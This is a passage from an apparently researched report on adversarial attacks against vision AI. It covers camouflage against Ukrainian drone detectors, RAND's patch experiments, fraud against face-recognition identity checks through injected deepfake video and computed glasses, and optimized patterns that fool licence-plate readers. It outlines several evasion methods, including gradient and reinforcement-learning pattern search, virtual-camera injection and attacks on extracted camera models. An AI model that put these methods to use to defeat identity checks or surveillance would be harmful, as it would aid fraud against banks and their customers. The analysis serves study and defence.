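Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. He told RFE/RL that Ukraine would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that Russia could then change the paint, forcing Ukraine to retrain again. Brave1's remark about adapting is consistent with this, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a Ukrainian developer retrained a model on striped trucks.

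The best measurement of the effect comes from a radar simulation by the American research organization RAND. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, trained a model to find and identify military vehicles in radar images. They then added a bright spot at the centre of each vehicle, simulating a metal reflector about a foot wide. The model's mean average precision, which measures both finding vehicles and identifying them correctly, fell from 57% to 32%. After they retrained the model on images with the reflectors, its score rose to 56%.

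Much as Humphreys predicts for the trucks, a crude alteration worked well in the simulation until the model was trained on it. The simulation was easier for the defender, though, because every vehicle had the same reflector in the same place. A detector trained on zebra stripes might still miss a truck with the leaf pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate how long each step of such a response takes. Developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, and sending out new software takes hours. The time to notice the attack varies most, since it depends on luck and spot checks. In this case, Russian bloggers removed that delay by posting photographs of the trucks on Telegram. A few dozen photographs from the ground are a poor substitute for thousands from the air, but developers can also generate training images by computer. They could cover simulated trucks with random patterns so that the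 model has to learn to recognize a truck by its shape.

It is unclear whether that would defeat every possible pattern. Marijan warned that retraining a model too aggressively on one pattern might also make it flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed bombers and strike aircraft at Russian bases with old tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. The War Zone, the defence site for which Newdick writes, suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that use image matching, which compares the camera image with a stored picture of the target. Tyres break up the outline of the wings, so the two images match less well.

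In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the first chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a talk about AI and data that if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation of the theory. Moore's job involved such models, so her statement is good evidence that tyres can confuse them. But she called it a "classic unclassified example", and in the quoted remarks she doesn't say what Russia intended or whether any weapon missed an aircraft because of tyres.

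It is also uncertain whether the tyres were used against machine learning. Software can match images using fixed rules instead of a trained model, and a tyre-covered bomber would not count as an adversarial example against such software. A missile's programmers could then counter the tyres without retraining a model, by replacing the stored picture with a recent one that included them, although the ground crew could respond by moving the tyres.

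### Altered ships and painted decoys

Russia also added new shading to its Crimea-based warships in the same period to break up their silhouettes, according to Newdick, who believes it had the same purpose. RFE/RL reports that Russia painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to try to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

The painted outlines are meant to make the software report something that isn't there, whereas stripes and tyres are meant to make it miss something real. A decoy works best if it closely resembles a real target, so it doesn't have to be unlike the training data. Flat outlines are a very old kind of deception and could equally have been meant for people looking at satellite photographs, so they are weaker evidence than the tyres of an attempt to fool a machine.

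### Is there any sign of a computed pattern?

No published evidence suggests that anyone used a model's outputs or gradients to design the truck patterns. The paint is simple, the two known designs have little in common, and no design file or stencil is publicly known. The usual explanation for the stripes is that they are absent from the training data, and exploiting that gap would not require using a model to search for a pattern.

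The simple appearance doesn't rule out a computer search, however. A program could vary only the width, angle and position of white stripes and keep the combination that most reduced a detector's score, and the result might look exactly like the pattern on these trucks. Russian engineers would need a model to test against, either one taken from a crashed Hornet or a surrogate trained on pictures of their own trucks. Both are plausible for a state, but there is no public evidence of either.

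Ukraine could use its own detector to test whether the stripe layout was optimized. Analysts would generate several hundred random layouts with the same colours and amount of white, place them on images of the same truck, and compare their detector scores with the real layout's. If the real layout worked better against the detector than nearly all the random ones, somebody had probably optimized it, or had tried many layouts and kept the best. If it scored about average, it was probably guesswork.

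A search is even less likely for the tyres, because crews laid out whatever old tyres they had and would have found it hard to control the exact positions.

| Case | Optimized? | Malicious? | Deployed system? | Confirmed attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped and leaf-patterned trucks | No sign | Yes | Yes, if the target is the Hornet, as bloggers say | No. Photographs confirm the paint, but not its purpose or effect |
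| Military truck disguised as a dump truck | No sign | Yes | Unclear, as it may be meant for human operators | No |
| Tyres on bombers | No sign | Yes | Probably, in missiles and drones | No. A US official confirmed only that the method can work |
| Repainted warships | No sign | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Painted outlines of aircraft and submarines | No sign | Yes | Unclear | No |

The "Yes" entries under "Malicious" say nothing about whether camouflage is lawful.

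### What RAND found with printed patches

Armed forces have studied computed patterns for years. In the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues examined whether an enemy could use them to hide a valuable target from American surveillance. They first ran a small digital experiment to test how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a classifier that labelled 73% of ordinary test images correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. The attack cut accuracy to 8% when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither the design nor the training data and had to build a surrogate.

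That evidence suggests that secrecy would be a poor defence, though the attack altered every pixel in small digital pictures, and the researchers called the model and data simplistic. They then tested printed patches outdoors.

Researchers attached patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet as it drove around a high-desert property. They had computed the patches with full knowledge of the three target detectors. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, they interfered with the detectors only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because above that height the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. Even the successes were partial. In one example from 100 feet, the detector reported the Jeep as two objects.

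The test was not ideal, because none of the detectors had a category for Jeeps and one often mistook the bare vehicle for a building. Still, the attackers had every advantage except control of the camera's position, and lacking that control was enough to spoil the attack.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that patches would have to be enormous, perhaps the size of football fields, and that a moving vehicle could not use them on its roof or in its camouflage paint. They were considering surveillance from as high as 25,000 feet. An attack drone flies much lower, so their conclusion doesn't apply directly to the Russian trucks. The 100-foot limit is still discouraging for anyone trying to hide from a drone that is still searching.

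They also calculated that an attack with a 99% success rate would still expose a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This follows if the video runs at 30 frames a second and the detector succeeds in 1% of frames:

$$\frac{1}{30 \times 0.01} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

If each frame were an independent trial, a vehicle would have about a 5% chance of going undetected for ten seconds (0.99³⁰⁰). But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next. Detections would come in clusters, and a vehicle might stay hidden much longer than the calculation implies.

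RAND judged overall that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply, because cheaper and more effective ways to hide usually exist. Apruzzese and colleagues make the same economic argument about criminals. The RAND study did not examine decoys.

### Defence programmes and Saab's adversarial camouflage

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has nonetheless paid for work on the problem. Its GARD programme developed defences against inputs designed to deceive AI, including physical patches. A later programme, SABER, set out to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic conditions. Both are meant to find or fix weaknesses in American systems. They are evidence that the US military takes such attacks seriously, but not that an enemy has carried one out.

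Other official advice emphasises conventional hacking. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Department of the Air Force, recommends that testers attack the AI component itself, but describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against probably most adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker has access to the network. It relies on RAND and on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it adds little independent support. The claim also doesn't apply to a truck crew under a drone, because the crew has no network access.

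Suppliers have begun to discuss computed camouflage openly. In August 2026 the Swedish defence company Saab, which makes camouflage nets, published *Why camouflage designers can’t ignore AI*, an interview with Alexander Schwegmann of Germany's Fraunhofer research institute for optronics. The article describes "adversarial camouflage" as netting with patterns "mathematically designed to mislead AI systems". A net might carry features that a model associates with a tree, so that the model labels a tank as a tree even though no person would. Such a net would be an optimized input, and no optimized pattern is known to have appeared on a Russian truck.

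In the article, Saab presents this as an avenue to explore and doesn't offer such a net for sale. Schwegmann expects computed patterns to become more important as an addition to ordinary camouflage. For now, he calls their effects "sometimes quite fragile in the real world" because they depend on the geometry, the sensor and the distance, much as RAND found with its Jeep.

He also points to a weakness in all mass-produced nets. Manufacturers print them from a template, so the pattern repeats, and a model can learn to recognize the repetition. Schwegmann therefore suggests varying the pattern and scale more. For a computed pattern, that would mean checking that each variant still fooled the model. If every net had the same computed pattern, an enemy who captured one could retrain its detectors on the pattern and test whether it had been computed.

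## How criminals have beaten face recognition

Courts and police have described many successful attacks on face recognition that used stolen photographs, face-swapping software and forged documents, but no known account of a crime includes an optimized pattern. Face recognition is a good place to look for criminal use of such patterns because someone who tries to open a bank account with another person's face gets an answer within minutes, and the bank often keeps the pictures. The crew of a striped truck, by contrast, can't find out how a drone's software interpreted the paint.

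### The stages of a remote identity check

Banks and government services that deal with people online usually ask for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie or short video. The phone's camera captures the face, and an app sends the images on. Software then checks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, which is called a liveness test. The person may have to blink or turn their head. Finally, the software compares the face with a reference picture, such as the one on the document.

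For the comparison, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. A common measure of similarity is

$$s(x, r) = \frac{f(x)\cdot f(r)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(r)\rVert}$$

where *x* is the new picture, *r* is the reference picture and *f* is the network. If we treat the two lists as arrows, *s* is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and usually near 0 for two strangers. The software accepts the face if *s* is above a set threshold.

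| Target | What the system has to get right | Fraud aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference picture | Whose face is on file | Forged document, morphed passport photograph |
| Capture | Whether the images come from the device's camera | Injection attack |
| Liveness test | Whether a living person is present | Printed photograph, screen, mask, animated photograph |
| Comparison | Whether the two faces belong to one person | Face swap, make-up, optimized glasses |

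In the talk *Injection attack*, Carta (2025), the editor of a European technical specification on the subject, distinguishes presentation attacks, which occur in front of the capture device, from injection attacks, which occur just after the device in the processing chain.

A good photograph of the victim will match the reference picture, so an impersonator who has one only needs to make it pass for a living person. An optimized pattern instead makes someone else's living face match the reference picture.

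### The Shanghai tax invoices

The best-known case comes from an investigation into fake invoices in Hongkou, a district of Shanghai. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors issued a notice in January 2021 naming two defendants, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. Most of the detail comes from Lan Tianming's *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业* (2021) ("Cracking face recognition has become an underground industry"), a report for the state-run *Xinhua Daily Telegraph* that draws on the prosecutors and a suspect.

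The gang needed shell companies that could issue invoices, and registering one on a government platform required a face check. The suspect said members who specialized in these checks bought strangers' photographs and identity details for 30 yuan (about $4.60) a set. They used software to turn each photograph into a video of the face nodding, blinking and opening its mouth. During the check, a modified phone supplied this video while its camera stayed off.

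The invoices had a total face value of more than 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. This is the source of the $77 million that MITRE's fact sheet wrongly calls a loss and that AVID wrongly describes as money the pair collected. People who sell fake invoices normally charge a small percentage of the face value. At 2%, for example, the gang would have earned 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million.

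The number of offenders is also less clear than the databases suggest. Lan writes of several defendants who issued invoices. Zhu, in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, reports that two people received prison sentences and fines of up to 70,000 yuan for forging the face checks. According to Yuan Wei (2021), a reporter for a Shanghai newspaper, the forgers' crime was misusing personal data, and they had also helped other customers get past face checks in payment, security and shopping apps. So the two were probably suppliers to a larger gang.

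This was an injection attack, and the video counts as synthetic because software generated the movements. MITRE breaks the case into eight steps, which Prompt Risk DB reproduces. None of the steps is a search against a model, and the Chinese reports don't mention one either. Nobody has published the videos, so outsiders can't test them for a computed pattern, but the gang had no obvious need for one.

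Lan also reported prices, which is rare in this field. The specialists charged 25 to 300 yuan (about $4 to $46) a job. Another seller offered a ready-modified phone for 1,650 yuan (about $250), and chat groups of 100 to 300 people traded such services. To compete with a simple method this cheap and effective, a computed pattern would have to cost almost as little or work on checks that the videos could not pass.

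### Fraud since 2024

Later offenders have had better software but have mostly taken the same approach. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026) reports that in mid-2026, police in Jiaozhou, in China's Shandong province, broke up a group that had bought people's photographs and identity details for less than two dollars a set. The group animated the photographs and injected the videos through a virtual camera, a program that passes prepared video to an app as if it came from a real camera. The group allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts on social media and video apps. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* reports that courts in Guangzhou sentenced people to about a year in prison for selling personal data and AI-made videos for face checks.

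A Dutch fraudster used deepfakes based on his own face to open 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. In June 2026 a court in Amsterdam sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026). Some of the accounts were used for helpdesk fraud, in which criminals phone people and pose as their bank. The court also ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000 (Drimble, *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, 2026).

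DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), written during the trial, reports that prosecutors said a man used doctored images of himself to pass a bank's identity check, which compared a selfie with an identity document. It says some of the documents came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat. The fraud came to light when one application paired a woman's document with a man's face. The man denied knowing about the deepfakes and said somebody else had made them by taking over his computer remotely.

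In August 2026, Spain's national police arrested a man they accuse of making 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he targeted a company that issues digital certificates, which people use to sign documents electronically. Police say he used face-swapping software, altered photographs and forged documents. The software briefly failed, and the camera recorded his real face. The police summary gives no sum of money.

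Brazil's Federal Police launched Operation Face Off in May 2025 against a group suspected of taking over accounts on GOV.BR, the government's platform for online services. The suspects simulated the account holders' facial features, according to the blog Brownpipe, and police served five arrest warrants and 16 search warrants. An article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2025), apparently about the same case, says that artificial blinks, smiles and head turns defeated the liveness test. The fraudsters then withdrew other people's money and took out loans in their names. Neither source gives a total.

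Brazilian police also carried out an operation in Goiânia and São Paulo over suspected attempts to use AI to get past the face checks on 259 accounts at a digital bank, according to O Popular.

### Masks and morphed passports

Documented cases involving masks are much rarer. Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025), a review by the EU's police agency, gives only one real case of an attack with a false face. In 2010 a young man in a silicone mask of an elderly man got past border security in Hong Kong and boarded a flight to Canada before a flight attendant noticed his young hands. Europol doesn't mention any face-recognition system that examined him, so the case is weak evidence that masks can fool one.

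Criminals seldom use masks, which may be because photographs are cheaper and have worked better in laboratory tests. In the published results that Europol collects, printed photographs succeeded up to 96% of the time and pictures on a screen up to 98%, against systems that don't check for such attacks. Custom silicone masks, which cost about $3,000, succeeded only up to 57% of the time. The figures come from different experiments, so the ranking is rough.

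Morphing alters the reference picture in a passport, so the traveller can show a living, undisguised face at the border. Someone blends photographs of two people who look alike, and one of them applies for a passport with the blended picture. Suppose the network represents the two people's original photographs as vectors 80 degrees apart, so that they score cos 80° = 0.17 against each other. An ideal morph would lie halfway between, 40 degrees from each, and score 0.77 against both. If a border gate accepts any score above 0.5, either person can travel on the passport.

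Europol believes that some passports with morphed photographs have been in circulation, but it has no count. It says that even trained experts rarely detect more than 60% of manipulated photographs. Matjaž Torkar presented cases from Slovenia at a 2022 conference on face recognition. A morph has to resemble two real people, so ordinary blending of their photographs can produce one without any search against the passport gate's face recognition model.

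### Official reviews and vendors' figures

Europol stresses that most of the weaknesses academics report are still at the laboratory stage. But it has little evidence about crime, because there is no unified system for reporting attacks on biometric systems and police forces record them under different codes, as the trade news site Biometric Update notes.

Companies that sell identity checks and fraud detection publish their own figures. The security company Group-IB, for example, reported more than 1,100 deepfake attempts against one Indonesian lender in 2024. These vendors can see attempts that never reach the police, but they also decide what to call a deepfake and benefit from alarm about fraud, and outsiders usually can't check their figures.

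One official document, Europol's 2025 review of cybercrime, comes close to alleging that criminals use optimized inputs. According to Biometric Update, the review says that AI can support "adversarial learning" to create fake fingerprints that get past security checks, and treats such methods as a sign that criminals are exploiting AI. But Biometric Update's summary describes only what the technique can do, concerns fingerprints rather than faces, and names no case.

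### Computed glasses and hats

Researchers have repeatedly made face-recognition models misidentify a live person as someone else. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University printed glasses frames with colours computed to fool one such model. When one man wore a pair, the model identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. The rate was far lower for some other combinations of wearer and target, and the team had full knowledge of the model and took the photographs indoors.

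RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University's AI institute, announced a more practical version in early 2021. Its researchers used a single photograph of the person they wanted to impersonate to compute a pattern for a pair of glasses. Lan reports that someone wearing the glasses unlocked 19 smartphone models within 15 minutes. The team also got past the face checks in more than ten financial and government apps. It presumably designed the pattern on a surrogate model rather than on the products' own models.

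We would need results for glasses printed with a plain strip of the victim's face to know how much the computation contributed. Europol cites a consumer test in which a printed photograph fooled 40% of new phones, so some of the 19 phones might have opened with much less effort. But the glasses have an advantage over a photograph, because the wearer can blink or turn on request and so pass the liveness test as well as the face comparison.

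The computed patch on a hat, one of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues audited, would be less useful to a fraudster because it lowers the match between the wearer and their own picture. That might help someone on a watch list, but it would make a bank reject the customer. The physical pattern from MITRE's 2020 exercise was closer to what a fraudster needs, since it made a commercial service identify a face as a specific other person.

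Zhang Xudong, a product manager at RealAI, told Lan that criminals mainly attacked the liveness test and that computed attacks were an emerging threat. Zhang warned that commercial face-recognition systems are so alike that a single free tool spread online could work against many of them. RealAI has a commercial interest in that warning, but transfer attacks do rely on similarity between models. More than five years later, no known court or police account describes criminals using such a tool.

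### Does a tuned deepfake count as optimized?

Face-swapping software is itself a product of optimization. Europol describes a common way to train it, in which one network produces fakes and a second tries to detect them, which forces the first to improve. Many face-swapping programs also use a face-recognition model during training, and penalize the program by

$$L = 1 - s\big(G(x, r),\, r\big)$$

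where *G*(*x*, *r*) is the picture *x* with the face from *r* placed on it, and *s* is the similarity score. Training follows the gradient of *L* downwards, which raises the same kind of score that a bank uses for its comparison. The face-recognition model acts as a surrogate for the bank's, so a critic could reasonably call every such fake a transfer attack.

But that search takes place when developers build the program, and a fraudster can then apply the program to a new face without searching. The fake also works because it looks like the victim to people as well as to the software, whereas nobody would mistake a man in odd glasses for Milla Jovovich. If every output of a trained program counted as optimized, the term would cover fraudsters who knew nothing about the system they were attacking, and it would no longer distinguish criminals who search for a model's weaknesses from those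 who don't.

Cao Liang, a security expert at the Chinese company H3C, saw little point in distinguishing adversarial examples from attacks on liveness tests. He told Lan that both aim to fool the "machine eye". A bank needs to stop both, but they may call for different defences. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, trained a model to detect injected video from data about the camera's behaviour, without relying on the picture. Adding a computed pattern to the video would not help a criminal pass that check. If such checks force criminals back in front of a real camera, glasses with a computed pattern could become more attractive to them.

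A fake that a fraudster adjusts until the system accepts it is harder to classify. As with the driver's twenty stickers, the fake counts as optimized only if a program used the system's responses to redesign it.

The Spanish suspect allegedly made 38 attempts on 30 identities, or about 1.3 per identity. An attacker who sees only whether each attempt passes or fails typically needs hundreds of queries to produce one adversarial image, so the suspect almost certainly didn't search for one this way against the certificate company.

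The Jiaozhou group, which registered 80,000 accounts, had far more opportunity to improve its fakes by trial and error. Suppose one software setting gets 60% of fakes through a check and another gets 66% through. With 1,000 attempts at each setting, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 2 percentage points, so the better setting would probably stand out. With only 19 attempts at each, the shift is about 16 points, which hides the difference. The group could have improved its fakes step by step, as the advertisers on Tieba may have done with their noisy pictures, but no published report says that it did.

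It may not have needed to. In 2022 Li, Wang and colleagues used deepfakes to test the liveness services that large cloud companies sell, and found that most had no deepfake detection. The number of attempts also doesn't rule out a private search for adversarial examples on a surrogate model.

| Case | Optimized? | Malicious? | Deployed system? | Confirmed attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax invoices | No sign | Yes | Yes | Yes, by convictions |
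| Amsterdam bank accounts | No sign | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a conviction |
| Jiaozhou accounts | No sign | Yes, if the police are right | Yes | Police account only |
| Spanish digital certificates | No sign | Yes, if the police are right | Yes | Police account only |
| Brazilian government accounts | No sign | Yes, if the police are right | Yes | Police account only |
| Hong Kong mask | No sign | Yes | Unclear, as border staff may have been the only check | Yes, as a disguise |
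| Morphed passports | No sign | Yes | Unclear, as people also check passports | Reported cases, but no count |
| RealAI's glasses | Yes | No | No, a staged test of real products | Researchers' own account |
| MITRE's exercise | Yes | No | No, a staged test of a real service | MITRE's own account |

Police may already have evidence that could change the Spanish entry. They seized an encrypted laptop, phones and storage devices from the suspect. The case would pass all four tests if police find a program that recorded a face checker's responses and used them to alter the fakes, and can show that he used the altered fakes against the certificate company.

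## Computed patterns against number-plate readers

Campaigners against automated licence-plate recognition (ALPR), the cameras and software that find and read number plates, have used optimized patterns outside the laboratory. These American privacy campaigners have published software that computes the patterns, taken orders for clothes printed with them, and driven a patterned car past a surveillance camera. Nothing suggested that the hostile users in the war and fraud cases had computed a pattern. These campaigners certainly have, but they say they want to protect privacy.

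Their main target is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras serve more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to Anderson (2026) in the NPR report *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*. Police can look up where a car has been, and campaigners object that police can do this without a warrant.

### Three stages that can fail

A plate reader typically finds a vehicle in the image, then finds the plate, then reads the characters. Some programs skip the first stage and look for a plate directly. If errors in different characters are independent, the chance of logging the right number is

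$$P = P_v \times P_p \times q^{\,n}$$

where *P*ᵥ is the chance of finding the vehicle, *P*ₚ is the chance of then finding the plate, *q* is the chance of reading each character correctly, and *n* is the number of characters. Halving the chance of finding the vehicle or the plate halves the result. An attack on the reading stage can do as much damage with a small effect on each character. On a seven-character plate, lowering *q* from 99% to 90% cuts the chance of a fully correct reading from 93% to 48%.

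But police can use an imperfect reading. With *q* at 90%, the software still gets at least five of the seven characters right 97% of the time. According to a remark quoted in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier on Security, 2026), officers like to receive alerts on partial matches, and their trainers tell them to check the full number before acting. Flock's system can also track a car by its decals and racks (Schneier on Security, *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, 2026), so a strange pattern around the plate could help identify the car.

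### Jordan's overlays were random

In August 2025 the musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan released a video in which he put transparent printed overlays on a number plate to confuse plate readers. Depending on the pattern, the software misread the number or failed to detect the plate, according to Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025).

Published accounts disagree about whether Jordan optimized the patterns, but his own material shows that he didn't. *PlateShapez*, the software he published under the name bennjordan, adds "random gaussian shapes" to pictures of plates. Its settings include noise, warping and textures, but no step that uses a plate reader's response to redesign the pattern. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* says that "his model generates" the patterns, which suggests that he did optimize them.

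Coconote's machine transcript of the video explains the confusion. Jordan said the overlays were "just training data" for a future model that would design patterns nobody could see. He described making 1,000 copies of a traffic image with noise on the plate and running them through two models. To prepare the images for training, he sorted them into plates that both models missed, plates that both found but misread, and plates that at least one read correctly.

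So the overlays were random patterns that software had tested and sorted. This was the same method as the driver's twenty hand-drawn stickers on a larger scale, because the test results were used to choose which patterns to keep but not to design the next one. Guessing on this scale can still work well. If one random pattern in 200 fools a reader, someone who tries 1,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. Automation means that guesswork, like optimization, takes less effort, which helps explain why an attacker might never need a gradient.

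Jordan tried overlays on several readers, including open-source software and commercial products, while driving at low speed. Some worked and some failed. He did not test a Flock camera, and he warned viewers that the overlays were probably illegal on public roads.

### Frames that leave the plate uncovered

Scarecrow, which Max Harari released in 2026, puts the pattern on a frame around the plate and leaves the plate itself unchanged. According to its page on PyPI, a public software library, the program uses gradients to make a plate detector miss the plate. Like the researchers behind the 3D-printed turtle, Harari averages over simulated changes in angle, distance, lighting and blur. On the one test plate supplied with the program, the detector's confidence fell from 0.84 to 0.00.

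That test took place entirely in simulation, against a detector whose weights Harari had. In a post quoted by The Blaze (2026), he said that he had not tried the frame on a Flock camera. A test on a real camera matters because *REAP* (2023), a study of adversarial patches on more than 14,000 images of traffic signs, found that success in simpler digital simulations did not predict how well a patch would work in practice.

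Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested the same idea physically in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*. They printed a computed border and photographed it on a car. Their method, SPAR, attacked both the plate-finding and character-reading stages of fast-alpr, an open-source reader whose weights they had.

The two researchers, from the University of Texas at Austin, limited themselves to resources a hobbyist might have. They took 300 photographs of one car's plate and had ChatGPT and Claude write all the code. A print shop charged about $50 for the poster, which the researchers mounted behind the plate so that it showed only around the plate's edges. The total cost was under $100, not counting the evaluation.

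Researchers made one number-plate border to stop the software reading the plate correctly and another to make it report a particular false number. The first border cut correct readings by 49.2% across all conditions, and by 60% in full sunlight. Inserting the pattern digitally into photographs cut them by 72.5%, so printing and real lighting weakened the attack considerably. The second border produced the chosen false number in 13.8% of photographs, and in 17.8% at dusk. That number differed from the true one by only two characters, so a police search for partial matches might still have found the car.

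These reductions are relative to the software's performance on the plain plate. If it normally read 80% of photographs correctly, a 49.2% reduction would leave about 41%. Given five photographs of a passing car, the software would then have a 93% chance of reading at least one correctly, if the readings were independent. Consecutive photographs resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower, and the software would have to choose among conflicting readings. Still, a driver who wants to pass many cameras unrecorded needs a much more reliable pattern.

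At night, when Kalidasu and Ganapathy used a camera flash, the border meant to prevent correct readings increased them by 35%. They think this happened because the plate reflected the flash strongly while the matte poster did not, and because they had designed the pattern to make the detector draw its box around the whole border. That box helped the software find a plate it would otherwise have missed.

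Infrared flash is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the border on a real road. Jordan explains in a video that many police readers fire an infrared flash at night and take a very short exposure, so the image shows little except the plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy didn't test infrared cameras, but they suggest that printing the border on reflective sheeting would solve the problem.

The researchers argue that the border is legal in Texas because it covers no part of the plate. Courts there have held that a frame can be illegal if it covers any of the text, but the researchers cite no ruling on a computed pattern. They chose not to try the attack on commercial readers and did not release their software.

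Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *CIAplates*, attacked the commercial readers OpenALPR and Plate Recognizer. They used digital plates, which show the number on an electronic-paper screen, to display adversarial marks covering less than 6.2% of the plate. The attack succeeded against both readers, on a test bench and in real-world conditions. A driver could presumably clear the marks from the screen before a police officer looked at the plate, which would be harder with a sticker. The researchers also showed that countermeasures were practical.

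### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City, runs the largest of these projects, noRecognition. According to TechSpot, he spent about a year on it and ran some 31 million tests. He uses reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a pattern, gets a better score if the detection software misses the object, and gradually learns to make patterns that score well. These patterns fit the definition of an optimized input because the detection software's outputs shape the next pattern.

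A search of 31 million tests needs copies of the models, because running that many on a police camera would attract attention. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that Swearingen took apart the model file shipped on Flock cameras. If the cameras still run that version, he can design patterns on the model they use instead of relying on transfer from a surrogate.

Swearingen says his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tested. News reports link these algorithms to Flock plate readers, Axon body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. But hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hobbyist's summary of the project's research, lists the 11 as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models, none of which reads number plates.

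A pattern can "defeat" a detector without working every time. In simulation, one person detector, taken from the software of a deployed camera, missed a person in full patterned clothing in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). The project also tests plain black clothing that covers the same area, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the body.

Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns, leaving the number plate uncovered, and drove it past a Flock camera. They did this for a public demonstration at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in August 2026. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the camera filmed the car but its detection software logged nothing. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, but he added that the wheels had been a challenge.

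A fuller account in September described weaker results. Carscoops reported that the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera would save a photograph only if its confidence was at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera missed the car only after the team also wrapped the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

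None of the accounts mentions a control test with plain wrap over the same bodywork and windows. A car with no visible windows is unlike the cars in a detector's training data, whatever is printed on it, so a single-colour wrap might have worked as well. Swearingen's clothing tests include a plain control, which matters even more for the car test because success depended on covering the windows.

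Flock doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the demonstration, and there is no known independent replication. The result also depends on whether the reader's software detects the vehicle before looking for a plate. If it does, it will miss the plate whenever it fails to detect the car. A reader that looks for plates directly, as fast-alpr does, could read the Yaris's uncovered plate regardless of the bodywork.

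### Patterns for people who can't compute them

Shoppers can now buy patterns found by such a search. By 4 September 2026, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for noRecognition's T-shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters, according to rawveg. Swearingen has said vehicle skins could follow.

Kate Rose, a hacker and fashion designer, launched an earlier clothing line in 2019, printed with imitation number plates. The Parallax covered it at Def Con in *A hacker’s fall fashion line features faux license plates. Here’s why*. Rose wanted plate readers to record the clothes and fill their databases with false readings, whereas noRecognition's clothes are meant to prevent detection. She adjusted the shapes and lettering until they fooled an open-source reader, according to *This Shirt Hates Surveillance*.

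People without expertise can now mount these attacks on open-source models. Wearing a hoodie printed with an adversarial pattern requires no understanding of gradients, and making a pattern takes less expertise than it used to. Coding assistants suggested both of the main technical improvements in the SPAR project. In *Defeating AI License Plate Readers* (2026), a student describes using a mixture of noise, warping and other distortions to mislead plate readers for a university project.

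Konstantin Berlin of Sophos had argued that the real expense was producing many varied attacks that defenders couldn't recognize. Swearingen's system is designed to do that. According to Fast Company Middle East (2026), it produces new patterns every minute, and the first clothes come in runs of 50, with each pattern made for one person. He keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera companies can't train on them.

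Wearers still can't easily tell whether a pattern works on a particular camera. Someone who walks past a shop's camera learns nothing about what the software detected, and the shop may update its model without telling anyone, so a criminal who relied on the clothes would be trusting the seller's tests. In an interview, Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* treats detecting a person and recognizing a face as separate problems, so clothes that stop one system from detecting a body may not stop another from matching the wearer's face.

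### What drivers and vandals use

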